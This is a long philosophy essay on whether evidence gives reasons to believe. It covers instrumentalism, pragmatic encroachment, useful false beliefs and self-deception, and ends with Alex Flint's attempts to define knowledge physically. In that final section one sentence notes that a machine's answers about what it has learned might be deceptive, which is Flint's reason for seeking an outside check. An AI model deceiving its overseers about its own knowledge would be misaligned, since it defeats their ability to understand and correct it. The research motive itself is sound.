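An instrumentalist could say that Max does want the truth about the character, but wants suspense more. According to the handout, this might work for the film but not for Humphrey's siblings, because Kelly has no competing wish to stay ignorant about them. Another suggestion is that beliefs by their nature aim at truth, so anyone who has a belief about Humphrey has the goal of getting it right. Kelly compares this to arguing that because hearts aim to pump blood, anyone with a heart has the goal of having a heart that pumps blood. The suggestion also fails to explain how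 evidence could give someone a reason to form a belief about a subject when she has none.

### Looking for a goal that Max has

Willoughby thinks ordinary people in Max's position would serve plenty of their goals better by believing the colleague. If Max refuses to believe him, the colleague may feel distrusted, and others may think Max is strange. Max could then miss out on a promotion or an invitation to a party. We can stipulate that Max doesn't care about any of this, but the more goals we remove, the less he resembles a real person.

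These social reasons don't quite match the reason the shout seems to provide. If Max had already seen proof that the character survived, his colleague would be just as hurt by being doubted, but Max would have no evidential reason to believe him. The colleague's feelings therefore give Max a reason to agree with him whatever the evidence is. Max's wish to seem sensible is a closer match, but he could satisfy it by groaning at the news while privately doubting it. Willoughby thinks most people couldn't keep up such a deception in general, though it seems Max could manage it once.

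Other instrumentalists have tried to show that following the evidence always serves some goal. Willoughby (2023), in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*, tests several of their proposals on the case of Max. Mark Schroeder's proposal relies on the chance that accuracy will matter later. Max might meet someone he has a crush on who wants to discuss the finale, or hear a radio competition that asks about it. On Schroeder's view, any chance of promoting a goal counts as a reason, so these possibilities give Max a reason to follow the evidence.

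Willoughby first tries to construct a case without any such chance. Suppose Max cares only about getting through the day and watching his show, and an all-powerful god ensures that following the evidence won't affect either goal. Then even Schroeder's reason disappears. Willoughby's main objection is that reasons of this kind are too easy to find. Ignoring the evidence might also pay off one day, but we don't normally think this gives us a reason to ignore it. Schroeder therefore has to explain why the slim chances that following the evidence will pay off are special. He says, roughly, that they come from the activity of believing itself. Willoughby answers that if this is right, it already explains why Max has a reason to follow the evidence, and the slim chances are unnecessary.

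Usefulness may also give Max too weak a reason to believe his colleague. Suppose he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a conversation in which knowing the ending would benefit him by 10 units, and a spoiled finale would harm him by 5. The expected benefit is 0.01, so by expected utility his reason not to believe his colleague is 500 times as strong as his reason to believe. Schroeder doesn't weigh reasons by expected utility, but he needs some other account of how such a small chance could provide what looks like a decisive reason.

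Hilary Kornblith argues instead that following the evidence is a good general policy for getting whatever people want, even if it doesn't help in every case. Adam Leite described a similar view without adopting it. For Max, the idea would be that believing his colleague keeps him in the habit of respecting evidence, and he will need that habit later.

Willoughby presents this view with a dilemma, borrowed from an objection to rule consequentialism, the moral theory that we should follow the rules with the best results. If believing the colleague does help Max to keep a useful habit, that is just one more way this particular belief might be useful. The appeal to habit then has the same problem as Schroeder's chances, since almost anything Max does could be practice for something, even blowing a raspberry. If believing the colleague doesn't help Max at all, then his reason to stick to the policy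 has nothing to do with usefulness. Willoughby also imagines that Max is about to die and wants only to watch his show. The habit has hardly any time left to help him, yet the evidence seems as good a reason as before.

Michelle Dyke argues that reasons of evidence come from the shared aims of the communities we belong to, so Max can have such a reason whatever he wants. This would explain why his reason seems not to depend on his love of suspense. But Willoughby objects that Dyke doesn't explain how a community's aim becomes a reason for a member who doesn't share it. Belonging to a community with sexist aims doesn't give someone a reason to pursue them. Max might also belong to a fan club whose members all try to avoid spoilers. We wouldn't say that the club's aim gave him evidence against his colleague, or even cancelled the evidence he had. Dyke would therefore have to say which communities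 count, which would be hard to do without assuming that evidence matters.

The handout discusses another social proposal, by Stephen Grimm, who suggests judging a belief by how well it serves everyone's practical goals, since other people may need what we know. Somebody might ask Max, for example, how the series ended. Grimm relies on the principle that we are generally obliged to keep something if keeping it might help others. The handout objects that we would then have to avoid crumpling a random sheet of paper in case somebody wanted a smooth one.

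### Giving up the claim that evidence always binds

Willoughby is an instrumentalist too, but he thinks it is a mistake to look for a reason in every possible case. Almost no tool is useful in every situation, and he sees no reason to expect evidence to be an exception. He starts instead from health, which helps with so many other things that we tell people to exercise and eat vegetables without first checking whether they want to be healthy. Willoughby calls such a goal an embedded goal. A person can have one without ever thinking about it, as long as achieving it would promote many of her other goals.

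Embedded goals change less than ordinary wishes do. Someone may want to go for a walk only on some evenings, but walking is good for her health every evening. Some goals are also more deeply embedded than others. Making money is an embedded goal for most people today, but it wasn't for a prehistoric toolmaker, who had no use for it. Gathering resources was an embedded goal for her and still is for us. Willoughby thinks following the evidence is among the most deeply embedded goals, because people need accurate beliefs to find coffee, make long-term plans and be trusted.

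Willoughby's account of embedded goals answers a worry that Mathew Lockard raised about other versions of instrumentalism. If being rational required wanting one's beliefs to be true, young children and animals that have no concept of belief or truth could not be rational or irrational. On Willoughby's account, a child playing her first game of chess has the embedded goal of castling early because she wants to win, even if she has never heard of castling. Similarly, a toddler can have the embedded goal of following the evidence.

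Some people lack even a deeply embedded goal. Someone in constant agony who wishes only for it to stop may have no reason to protect her health. And if Max's only goal were to believe that the character survived, Willoughby thinks he would have no reason to follow the evidence. If he convinced himself that he had no evidence of the character's death, he would be neither epistemically rational nor irrational. We could still say that he had broken the norms of evidence, but those norms would have no authority over him.

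Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Willoughby thinks they are applying a rule of thumb too widely. Evidence matters to almost every real person almost all the time, so we treat it as if it always mattered, and the mistake rarely harms us. He says we should not trust our judgement about a creature with one goal, since perhaps no such creature has ever existed. He also thinks his opponents have to accept a suspicious coincidence, because if we learned to respect evidence for its usefulness, it would be very lucky if respecting it also had a separate kind of authority.

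This is a reasonable explanation of our judgements about very strange agents. It is less clear what Willoughby should say about an ordinary Max who gets the spoiler in an anonymous note, when nobody will ever know whether he believed it. If Max has a strong reason to believe the note because following the evidence is *usually* useful, then Willoughby's own view faces the dilemma he raised for Kornblith. If Max has a reason only to the extent that this belief is useful, the reason is weak. Willoughby does count the chance that accuracy will matter later as part of what makes evidence useful, but that chance could easily be worth less than an evening's suspense. If he replies that the reason only looks strong because of our rule of thumb, then the rule misleads us about everyday cases too, and we can no longer dismiss the problem as being about imaginary creatures.

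### One false belief for many true ones

Kelly's objection depends on what people want. One way to avoid it is to say that, from an epistemic point of view, true beliefs are good and false beliefs are bad, and that a belief is justified if it promotes this good, whatever anyone wants. Max's wish for suspense would then be irrelevant. This is no longer instrumentalism in Kelly's sense, but it still explains why evidence binds us by appealing to a goal.

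In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Berker (2013) finds this structure throughout recent epistemology. The simplest form of reliabilism, for example, counts a belief as justified if it comes from a process that produces a high enough proportion of true beliefs. Berker compares such theories to utilitarianism, with truth in place of pleasure. Utilitarians have to consider killing one patient so that his organs can save five others. Similarly, people who think we should promote true belief have to consider sacrificing the truth about one question to learn the truth about many others.

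Berker illustrates this with a case that goes back to Roderick Firth. A scientist has thought carefully about whether God exists and concluded that he does not. She needs a grant from a religious organization that funds only believers, and she is too bad a liar to fake belief. With the money, she would learn many important truths and correct many of her errors. Suppose each true belief counts as +1 and each false one as −1. If the grant would bring her 1,000 new true beliefs, believing in God would greatly raise her total even if the belief were false. But hardly anyone would say this gain justifies the belief.

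Critics of utilitarianism complain that it ignores the separateness of persons, since a gain to five patients doesn't compensate the one who dies to save them. Berker thinks theories that judge beliefs by how well they promote truth similarly ignore the separateness of propositions, because whether someone should believe a claim doesn't depend on what believing it would do for her beliefs about other subjects. Most people accept some sacrifices of one person for many, but Berker thinks no such trade-off is acceptable between beliefs.

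A defender could count only whether a person's beliefs are true now, which is how Richard Foley describes the goal. The scientist's future discoveries would then not count in favour of her belief in God. Berker replies that this restriction looks designed to escape the objection, and that it fits badly with the fact that thinking takes time. Someone who starts work on a hard question wants to get it right eventually, not at that moment.

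He also offers a case without any delay. Someone believes three claims and then learns that they can't all be true. They seem equally plausible, and a friend who knows the answer tells her that exactly one is false. After a few minutes she gives up and goes back to believing all three. She now has two true beliefs and one false one, which is a net gain if a false belief is less than twice as bad as a true one is good. If it is worse than that, we can add claims. With *n* claims, one of which is false, and a false belief *c* times as bad as a true one is good, believing them all is a net gain whenever *n* − 1 is greater than *c*.

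This case is less convincing than the scientist's because it may not involve a sacrifice. Each of the three claims has a probability of 2/3. If a true belief scores 1 and a false one scores −1.5, believing any one of them has an expected value of 2/3 − 1.5/3, or about 0.17, on its own. Believing all three is worth 0.5, which is three times as much. So if the theory goes wrong here, it does so by permitting belief in anything that is probable enough, not by trading one claim for another. Berker argues against that too. If she may believe all three claims, then either she can't always trust what she deduces from her justified beliefs, or she could become justified in believing anything, since anything follows from a contradiction. Some philosophers would accept limits on deduction, though Berker finds both options unattractive.

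The scientist's case is still a problem for anyone who judges each belief by how much truth it brings, but less so for an instrumentalist who separates the content of a norm from its authority. She can say that the norm is to believe each claim on its own evidence, and that we have this norm because it is so useful. The scientist's belief in God would then be unjustified because it breaks the norm, however many discoveries it led to. Willoughby says his account leaves room for an answer to Berker, but he doesn't give one. The instrumentalist's answer doesn't explain why the scientist should *care* that her belief is unjustified when breaking the norm would serve her better.

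### Whether belief has norms of its own

David Papineau would say that she need not care unless something else of value is at stake. In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) argues that whenever we ought to believe the truth, it is for moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic reasons. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, just as drivers have a moral duty to be careful, and nobody thinks driving has a special kind of value of its own. He also applies a pragmatic criterion to belief itself, since he counts the importance of a subject and the resources needed to learn about it among the things that determine what to believe, and doesn't give truth priority over them.

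Papineau accepts that a norm of truth can make sense. A rule that we ought to believe every truth would absurdly require us to know everything, including how many blades of grass are on his lawn. But Daniel Whiting has suggested a better rule, that we may believe something if and only if it is true, which forbids errors without requiring us to learn trivia. Papineau thinks even this rule has no authority when an error would do no harm. If someone has a false belief about the kings of ancient Assyria, never acts on it and never mentions it to anyone, then in his view she has done nothing wrong.

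Papineau accepts that we would still call a careless belief about the Assyrian kings unjustified. He compares this to a chess commentator saying that moving the queen is the best move, meaning the best way to win. If you don't care about winning, and winning would badly upset your opponent, it doesn't follow that you ought to make that move. On this view, Max's colleague has made it correct by the standards of evidence for Max to believe that the character dies, but whether Max ought to believe it depends on what the belief would do for him and for others. Papineau therefore rejects the third premise of Kelly's argument if "reason" means something with real authority.

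Barry Maguire and Jack Woods also distinguish between being correct by a standard and being what someone ought to do. Willoughby doubts that this distinction can explain our judgement about Max. Anyone can invent a standard that requires us all to hop on one leg, but we don't feel that it gives us a reason to hop. Something must make the standard of evidence special, and he thinks the best candidate is that it is nearly always useful. Papineau can agree, since he says that talk of justified belief presupposes that avoiding error is valuable, and that it generally is.

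Simion's account gives evidence more authority than this, since it treats failing to take up available evidence as a malfunction, whatever the person wants. Willoughby criticizes a related proposal by Kate Nolfi, who derives norms of belief from the function belief evolved to serve. He says that his body evolved to store fat, but he has plenty of food and would rather it didn't. The function of a bodily system matters to him only if it serves his ends. If the same goes for belief, Max could admit that his mind malfunctioned when he ignored the shout and still ask why that should matter to him.

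Papineau also argues that a special norm of belief would be hard to weigh against everything else that matters. He imagines John, whose family has a history of an untreatable cancer. John has it too, but he feels well, is confident that he is healthy, and doesn't take the simple test that would tell him otherwise. He is happier as a result, and we can suppose that his mistake makes no practical difference to anybody. If his belief broke a special norm, we would have to ask whether this was bad enough to outweigh the distress he avoided. Papineau sees no way to measure how bad it was. And if the breach had no degree of badness, it would be hard to see how it could affect what John ought to do.

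We can assess John's two choices separately, though. He doesn't take the test, which is easy to defend because the result could not help him. He is also confident that he is healthy, although he knows about his family. He could have skipped the test and still thought it fairly likely that he was ill. That belief would fit his evidence better but bring back some of the distress. Papineau has to say that, if nobody else is affected, John's comfort is enough to make his confidence acceptable. A follower of Kelly can agree that John is better off and still say that he has no reason to think he is well.

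## Useful false beliefs and practical stakes

John's confidence in his health harmed nobody else, but in 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a case in which people drowned because of someone else's comfortable belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a shipowner suspects that his ship is unsafe. Repairs would be expensive, so he pushes his doubts aside until he sincerely believes the ship is sound. He sells tickets, the ship sinks, and he collects the insurance money. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had.

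### Clifford and James

Clifford required evidence for every belief, which is an epistemic criterion, but he defended it partly by its consequences, as some instrumentalists do. The Spectator, which reported his argument in January 1877, quotes him as conceding that one badly supported belief may do no great harm. But he worried that people who believe such things become credulous, and that a society that stopped testing its beliefs would "sink back into savagery."

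In his 1896 reply to Clifford, William James set out two laws, to know the truth and to avoid error, and he thought Clifford cared too much about the second. In a passage that the University of Notre Dame reproduces, he compares Clifford to a general who tells soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. James thought the fear of error was itself a wish, although Clifford saw himself as defending reason against wishful thinking. Broadview Press' *The True and the Useful* (2011) quotes James's description of Clifford's rule as "only intellect with one passion laying down its law."

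James allowed belief without sufficient evidence only if the evidence was not compelling either way, the person could take both answers seriously, the matter was momentous, and doing nothing amounted to a choice. Ichikawa (2024), in *The Ethics of Belief (From a Philosophical Perspective)*, discusses one of James's examples, in which robbers hold up a train. The passengers could stop the robbers together, but nobody has much evidence about what the others will do. If each passenger believed that the others would fight, they would all fight, and the belief would be true.

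The passengers arguably do have evidence, because they know what such a belief would lead to. The same goes for a patient whose confidence improves her chance of recovery. But this evidence may not be enough to justify being sure. If confidence raises her chance from 40% to 60%, her evidence supports a credence of only 0.6.

Ichikawa finds it odd that James accepted Clifford's word "insufficient", since it is nearly true by definition that nobody should believe anything without *sufficient* evidence. James could instead have asked how much evidence is enough.

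### How probable is probable enough?

Suppose a true belief has a value of R, a false one has a value of −W, and having no belief either way has a value of 0. If someone has a credence of c in a claim, the expected value of believing it is cR − (1 − c)W, which is above 0 when c is greater than W/(R + W). If R is 1, this threshold is 0.5 when W is 1, 0.75 when W is 3, and 0.9 when W is 9. Someone who cared only about avoiding error would have an R of 0 and a threshold of 1, so she would believe nothing.

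An error has to count for at least as much as a truth to rule out contradictory beliefs. If R were 2 and W were 1, for example, the threshold would be 1/3, and someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain would do best to believe both that it will rain and that it won't. As long as W is at least as large as R, the formula doesn't tell us how large W should be.

In *Dr. Truthlove*, Easwaran (2015) imagines an author who loves true beliefs and hates false ones. She believes every claim in the book she has just written, but also believes that the book contains an error, because every earlier book on the subject did. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, her credence in each is 0.99, and her threshold for belief is 0.9. Her credence that at least one claim is false is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 0.95, so she believes that too. As in Berker's case of the three claims, her beliefs can't all be true.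 But she expects 297 of the 300 claims to be true and 3 to be false. If each true belief scores 1 and each false one scores −9, her expected score is 297 − 27 = 270, and she would score 0 by believing none of them. She does better by accepting a few false beliefs to gain many true ones, which is the sort of trade-off James had in mind.

### Whether practical stakes may set the threshold

So far, R and W have measured only how good it is to be right and how bad it is to be wrong. Errors also have bad practical effects. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, mentions a cook with good evidence that a friend is not allergic to peanuts. Suppose her credence that he is not allergic is 0.98. She may believe it if W is 9, which might suit a conversation about the friend's tastes, but not if W is 999, which might suit cooking him a meal and puts the threshold at 0.999.

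Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, in a 2002 paper, and Jason Stanley, in a book soon afterwards, argued that what a person knows can depend on practical matters like these. In one of Stanley's cases, Hannah finds a long queue at her bank on a Friday and remembers that it was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If nothing much depends on her deposit, she can come back tomorrow. If she has a large bill to pay and no money in her account, she had better check. The argument is roughly this:

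1. If Hannah knows that the bank will be open tomorrow, it is reasonable for her to act on that.
2. When the bill is due, it isn't reasonable for her to act on it.
3. So she doesn't know it when the bill is due, though with the same evidence she would know it if little depended on it.

Stanley explains such cases by the high stakes, but Weatherson thinks the odds matter instead. He describes a game in which Anisa sees a red sentence and a blue one, picks a colour, and wins $50 if she correctly says whether that sentence is true. The red sentence is "Two plus two equals four." The blue one is "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415", which she read last night in a reliable book. If she picks blue, she will win, but she will have taken a pointless risk. Weatherson concludes that she knew the date last night but doesn't know it during the game, even though only a $50 prize is at stake.

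In general, suppose that acting on a claim, compared with playing safe, will gain someone G if the claim is true and lose her L if it is false. She should act on it only if the odds in its favour, c/(1 − c), are greater than L/G. This is the earlier threshold with L in place of W and G in place of R. In Weatherson's example, Darja can win $50 by giving the date of Franz Ferdinand's assassination, and she may look it up first. Suppose she values the effort of looking it up at 10 cents. Compared with looking it up, answering from memory gains her 10 cents if she is right and loses her $49.90 if she is wrong, so she should do it only if her credence is above 0.998.

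A high-stakes choice doesn't always involve long odds. Suppose a hiker in a forest fire has to run left or right at once, and only one path is clear. A mistake would be equally bad either way, so L equals G and she should go left if her credence that the left path is clear is above 0.5. On Weatherson's view, the danger alone doesn't stop her from knowing which way is safe.

He also counts theoretical interests. If Anisa merely wondered exactly how probable it was that the battle took place in 1415, she would stop knowing the date, because taking it as settled would commit her to answering "100%." She would know it again when she went back to her ordinary concerns.

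The usual reply, which philosophers call purist and Weatherson calls orthodox, is that Anisa knows the date throughout. She should still pick red, because it is slightly more probable that two plus two is four than that the battle was in 1415. Weatherson answers with a much worse bet, in which a baby gets one second of joy if the battle was in 1415 and all of humanity suffers forever if it wasn't. A sensible person would refuse, but if she still knows the date, it seems she must explain her refusal by saying that the battle was in 1415 but might not have been, which sounds absurd.

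The purist can reply that it sounds just as strange to lose knowledge of medieval history because someone offers you a bet, and to get it back when they withdraw the offer. Weatherson accepts that every view of these cases has some hard-to-believe consequence.

Much of this dispute goes away if the agent keeps credences. The cook can have the same credence, 0.98, when she talks about her friend and when she cooks for him. Her interests then determine whether she treats the question as settled or phones him, which is a decision about inquiry. Weatherson would resist this solution because he thinks interests also affect what counts as evidence, and credences depend on evidence. When Parveen glimpses an old friend across a restaurant, his presence is ordinarily part of her evidence, with a probability of 1. But in Anisa's game, she shouldn't bet on it as readily as on two plus two being four.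 A purist could say that Parveen's evidence was only ever that she *seemed* to see him. Weatherson thinks that treating all such cases this way would leave us too little evidence to support most of our beliefs. This is a serious worry, though a purist might accept a probability slightly below 1 for nearly everything we see.

Even if Weatherson is right, the cook's hope that her friend has no allergy does nothing to support the belief that he hasn't.

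### Whether a benefit can be a reason to believe

A more radical view is that a belief's benefits can count in its favour whether or not it is true. In Ichikawa's example, someone offers you a million dollars to believe that he has a pet parrot. If a belief brings a bonus of B either way, its expected value is cR − (1 − c)W + B, and the threshold falls to (W − B)/(R + W). With R at 1 and W at 9, a bonus of 4 lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5. A bonus above 9 makes the threshold negative, so the belief would be worth having even if it were certainly false.

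Rinard (2017), in *No Exception for Belief*, defends this kind of view. She imagines a machine with three buttons. One takes you to a rainforest, another plays music you love, and the third makes you believe in an afterlife, although your evidence is strongly against it. You have read that all three are correlated with happiness. If it can be rational to listen to the music because it will make you happy, Rinard thinks it can be rational to believe in the afterlife for the same reason. Under her principle of Equal Treatment, whatever determines whether it is rational to wear a raincoat or mow the lawn also determines whether a belief is rational.

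Her first argument is that one theory for everything is simpler than a special theory for belief. Like instrumentalism, Equal Treatment can explain why evidence usually matters, since true beliefs are usually useful. It also allows exceptions, such as an athlete who will perform better if she is sure of winning, or a couple who sincerely promise to stay together although they know that about half of such marriages end in divorce. Rinard compares always following the evidence to always singing in tune, which is nearly always best, but not when a tyrant will torture the singer for it.

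Many philosophers reply that the million dollars is the wrong kind of reason, because it is a reason to *get yourself* to believe in the parrot rather than a reason to believe in it. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, makes a similar distinction and points out that it can be rational to cause yourself to have an irrational belief. An athlete with overwhelming evidence that she will do badly is rational to believe it, even if the belief makes her do worse.

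Rinard objects that if a belief can be rational in one sense and irrational in another, rationality can require us both to have the belief and to lack it, which nobody can do. But Kelly can assess the act of pressing the button separately from the belief it produces, so he doesn't have to give conflicting instructions. *Equal treatment for belief* (Rinard 2018) is about the "should" that settles what to do when someone is deliberating. If you have rightly decided to press the button, it isn't obvious what more you learn from hearing that the resulting belief will be irrational. Here the dispute is close to the one about Papineau's chess commentator, and it concerns whether the standards of evidence have any authority of their own.

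Nishi Shah objects that "truth is hegemonic with respect to doxastic deliberation", meaning deliberation about what to believe (quoted in Pasnau 2018, *Belief in a Fallen World*). If you ask yourself whether to believe in the parrot, you will soon ask whether there is a parrot, and the money has no bearing on that.

Rinard has a good answer to the simpler complaint that we can't control our beliefs. You can't believe that pigs fly just by closing your eyes and trying hard, but you can't join a professional association that way either. Both take indirect steps, and her machine would make belief as easy as pressing a button. It is less clear that this answers Shah. You can join an association for the money and still see the money as your only reason to be a member. It seems much harder to believe in a parrot while thinking that only the money counts in favour of the belief. Rinard argues that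 people can base beliefs on such considerations, and Pasnau suggests that they do so by not giving weight to all their evidence. He mentions a student who wouldn't study philosophy because she was unwilling to risk her Christian faith. As he tells it, though, she avoided arguments she hadn't yet heard, which is easier than believing against arguments she had weighed. Pasnau himself suspects that something closer to Clifford's rule may be right for credences.

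A person can seek comfortable beliefs without violating an epistemic criterion. Kelly points out that someone who always believes what her evidence supports can still choose what to investigate. She could look further only into questions where the evidence is unwelcome.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in some pleasant claim, and she believes it and stops looking for evidence once her credence reaches 0.9. She can't expect evidence to raise or lower her credence on average, so her chance of ever reaching 0.9 is at most 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. If she found out the truth instead, she would have a 50% chance of believing the claim. So the policy gives her a few more pleasant beliefs, but by her own credences a tenth of the beliefs she forms this way will be false.

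### Alarms that go off too often

Some psychologists think that people have evolved to make certain useful errors. Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle defend error management theory, which holds that natural selection favours a bias towards whichever mistake is less harmful. A smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast is annoying, but one that misses a fire can kill. Similarly, people tend to judge that an approaching sound will reach them sooner than it does, which would give them extra time to get out of the way.

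Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson have pointed out that when one error is more harmful than another, this is a reason for cautious *action*, which doesn't require a false belief. Suppose a walker hears a rustle and has a well-founded credence of 0.1 that it is a snake. Jumping back does 1 unit of harm and being bitten does 100. Standing still has an expected harm of 10, so she should jump. She should jump at any credence above 0.01, so she doesn't need to believe that a snake is likely.

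Exaggerating the danger could also harm her elsewhere. Raising her credence to 0.5 wouldn't change the jump, but it might lead her to take a detour with a loss of 30 to avoid an expected loss of only 10. An accurate credence would serve her well in both decisions.

Haselton and Nettle's theory could still be right about creatures that can't calculate in this way. If an animal's brain has no good way to combine the probability of a harm with its severity, an exaggerated sense of danger may be the easiest way to make it cautious. But people's caution is weak evidence that they have such a bias, because someone with accurate credences would also jump at most rustles that turn out to be harmless.

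### Thinking too well of oneself

In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most healthy people think too highly of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future, and that these positive illusions do them good. As an example of the first illusion, Ola Svenson reported in 1981 that 93% of a group of American drivers rated themselves as more skilful than the group's median driver, although at most half the group could have been.

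It is harder to show that overrating oneself helps. In 2019 Michael Dufner and colleagues combined results from 299 samples, with more than 120,000 people in total. People who overrated themselves tended to be more satisfied with life and less depressed, and the same pattern appeared in studies that followed people over time. Strangers also tended to think well of them, but people who had known them for longer did not.

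Suppose two people each rate their own intelligence at 8 out of 10, but tests put one at 8 and the other at 5. If they are equally happy, the benefit seems to come from having a high opinion of oneself rather than from overestimating oneself. In 2019, Sarah Humberg and colleagues compared these two explanations, and their results mostly favoured the first.

The second person might still need an illusion to be as happy as the first, but she could also try to make the flattering belief true. Kelly thinks this is common, and suggests that some people exercise partly because they would hate to believe they were overweight.

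### Beliefs that keep one's friends

A false belief can also be useful because of how other people react to it. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi argues that people are likely to believe things for social reasons when being wrong does them almost no harm, other people care what they believe, and the evidence is too complicated to check easily. Political and religious beliefs often meet all three conditions.

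Joshi's example is Susan, who thinks human-caused climate change is bunk. Susan may suffer a great deal if society gets climate policy wrong, but her own opinion has almost no effect on the policy. Suppose a bad policy would reduce her welfare by 10,000 units and her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the matter. Her mistake then reduces her expected welfare by only 0.001 units. If agreeing with her neighbours is worth even 1 unit, she is better off agreeing. Her neighbours can all reason the same way, and together they may get the policy that harms them.

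Susan could pretend to agree, but Joshi thinks people are fairly good at noticing insincerity, and that keeping up a pretence is uncomfortable. He also doesn't think she chooses her belief, since most people couldn't make themselves believe that the earth is flat, even for a billion dollars. Social rewards affect which evidence she looks for and which arguments she criticizes, so the belief seems to her to rest on the evidence. Joshi cites a study by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people who were good with numbers still made statistical errors when the data conflicted with their politics. Knowing more about politics typically makes such biases worse.

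Some of these may not be real beliefs. Weatherson mentions Hugo Mercier's argument that many people who endorse conspiracy theories don't act as if they believe them. Where that is so, people get the reward for what they say and can still rely on accurate beliefs when they act.

Joshi thinks people who notice that they meet his three conditions should become less confident. If Susan would have held her view whether or not it was true, her confidence is weak evidence about the climate. She can accept this without deciding that her neighbours are wrong.

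### The cost of deceiving oneself

Rinard's athlete has to know a lot to tell whether a false belief would help her. Suppose she has a 30% chance of winning a race with a prize of 100, and believing that her chance was 80% would raise it to 35%. The belief would increase her expected winnings from 30 to 35. But a rival might offer her 50 to stay out of the race. She would take the money if her beliefs were accurate, but with the false belief she would value the race at 80 and refuse, so her expected winnings would be 35 instead of 50.

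So the belief gains her 5 if nobody makes the offer and loses her 15 if somebody does. It is worth having only if the chance of an offer is below 25%. To work this out, she needs the real figures of 30% and 35%, which she has to stop believing. She can do the calculation before she adopts the belief, but she can't redo it properly if her circumstances change. If the offer came, she would calculate with 80%, conclude that she was right to refuse, and see no sign of a mistake.

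Clifford's shipowner is in the same position once he has convinced himself. He can no longer weigh the price of repairs against the danger to his passengers, because he doesn't think there is any danger. The athlete could have a coach who knew her real chances and handled any offers, but the shipowner would need someone else to decide whether the ship should sail.

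## Raw records and the models made from them

An agent that has chosen its questions and formed its beliefs still has to decide what to store. A ship's crew exploring a coast, for example, could film all of it, which would produce a raw record, or draw a chart, which would be a model. Most captains would rather have the chart, but if we judge the two only by how many bits of information they contain about the coast, a chart drawn from the film can never be better, because it can't contain more than the film does.

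### Knowledge in a shipping container

In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), Alex Flint tries to define in physical terms what it means for part of the world to gain knowledge. He imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and someone who claims that knowledge is accumulating at a particular spot in it. Flint wants a way to check this claim without assuming which things in the container are agents or computers. His motive is partly practical, as he explains in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). He would like to be able to tell whether a machine had learned more than its makers expected without relying on its own answers, which might be deceptive.

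He first considers, and rejects, the idea that knowledge accumulates wherever something comes to look more like its surroundings, as a chart of a coast does while someone draws it. We could test for this resemblance by checking whether the light and dark patches on the chart predict those in a photograph of the coast. But if the crew saved the same chart as a computer file, the file would contain the same knowledge even though nothing in the memory chips would look like a coastline.

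Mutual information avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how a thing represents its surroundings. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places in the container, and a computer with a camera finds it and stores its location. If we repeated this many times with the object in different places, the state of the memory would always determine the location. The memory would therefore have 3 bits of mutual information with the object's location, whatever code the computer used.

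But light from the object also hits everything else around it, including the computer's own case. Each photon might move an electron or break a chemical bond there. These traces depend on where the object is, so the case could also end up with 3 bits about its location and, by this definition, know as much as the computer.

One commenter objected that other light would make these traces too noisy to carry information. Suppose the object is on the left or the right, and each trace indicates the correct side 60% of the time. A single trace provides only about 0.03 bits of information. But a thousand independent traces would almost certainly identify the correct side, and a computer case has room for far more than that. So noise weakens Flint's example but doesn't clearly refute it.

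Mutual information is also a strange measure of self-knowledge. A computer that examines its own processor under a microscope and draws a circuit diagram seems to learn something about itself. But the mutual information between any object and itself is its entropy, so by this measure a rock already knows everything about itself.

### Counting only orderly information

In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint tries to exclude the traces in the case by counting as knowledge only information stored in an orderly way. A digital abstraction layer sorts a system's detailed physical states into groups so that the present group predicts the next one. A computer's memory cell, for example, counts as "high" or "low" whatever the exact arrangement of its electrons. Someone who knows which cells are high can predict what the computer will do next without knowing where any electron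 is. If we sorted the cells by whether they held an even number of electrons, we could predict almost nothing.

Flint then considers defining knowledge as the mutual information between these groups in some region and the detailed state of the whole system. Under this definition, what the computer has stored counts as knowledge, but the scattered traces in its case do not.

The definition also counts a computer that does nothing but save every picture its camera takes. This computer has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as one that builds a model from the same pictures. Flint thinks this is a flaw in the definition. He would be mildly concerned to discover that his robot vacuum was storing its sensor data, but much more concerned if it had used the data to build sophisticated models of human psychology. But building the models would not increase the vacuum's mutual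 information with its surroundings, because it would make no new observations.

Flint had also hoped that the layers would explain self-knowledge, but he gave this up when a commenter pointed out that the arrangement of a computer's electrons already determines which cells are high and which are low. The mutual information between the electron arrangement and the cells' states is therefore just the entropy of those states, which was the original problem.

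### Three go-karts

In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint next considers the idea that knowledge is whatever makes effective action possible. His first example is a computer that is searching for a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. At the start, the computer has a good chance of finding the satellite wherever it is. Just before transmitting, it is set to aim at one place and will fail if the satellite is somewhere else. So as the computer learns, its success depends more and more on the world being a particular way.

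He then describes three go-karts, each driven by a computer:

- The modelling kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of the turn ahead and plans its steering to fit.
- The bumping kart drives straight until it hits a wall, makes a small correction and drives on. It gets round the track in this way without building any model of it.
- The recording kart drives exactly like the bumping kart, but it also saves the data from a variety of sensors on a hard drive.

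The recording kart has more mutual information with the track than the modelling kart does. To show that it nevertheless knows less, Flint imagines freezing the world just as a kart enters a right turn, replacing the turn with a left one, and restarting the world. The modelling kart has partly committed to going right and needs several observations to detect the change, so it handles the left turn worse than if it had approached one normally. The bumping kart does equally well in both cases, because it would have driven straight into the wall anyway. So does the recording kart, because its stored data don't affect its steering.

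Suppose, for example, that the karts take these times:

| Kart | Left turn approached normally | Left turn after the swap | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 4 seconds | 9 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Bumping | 8 seconds | 8 seconds | 0 |
| Recording | 8 seconds | 8 seconds | 0 |

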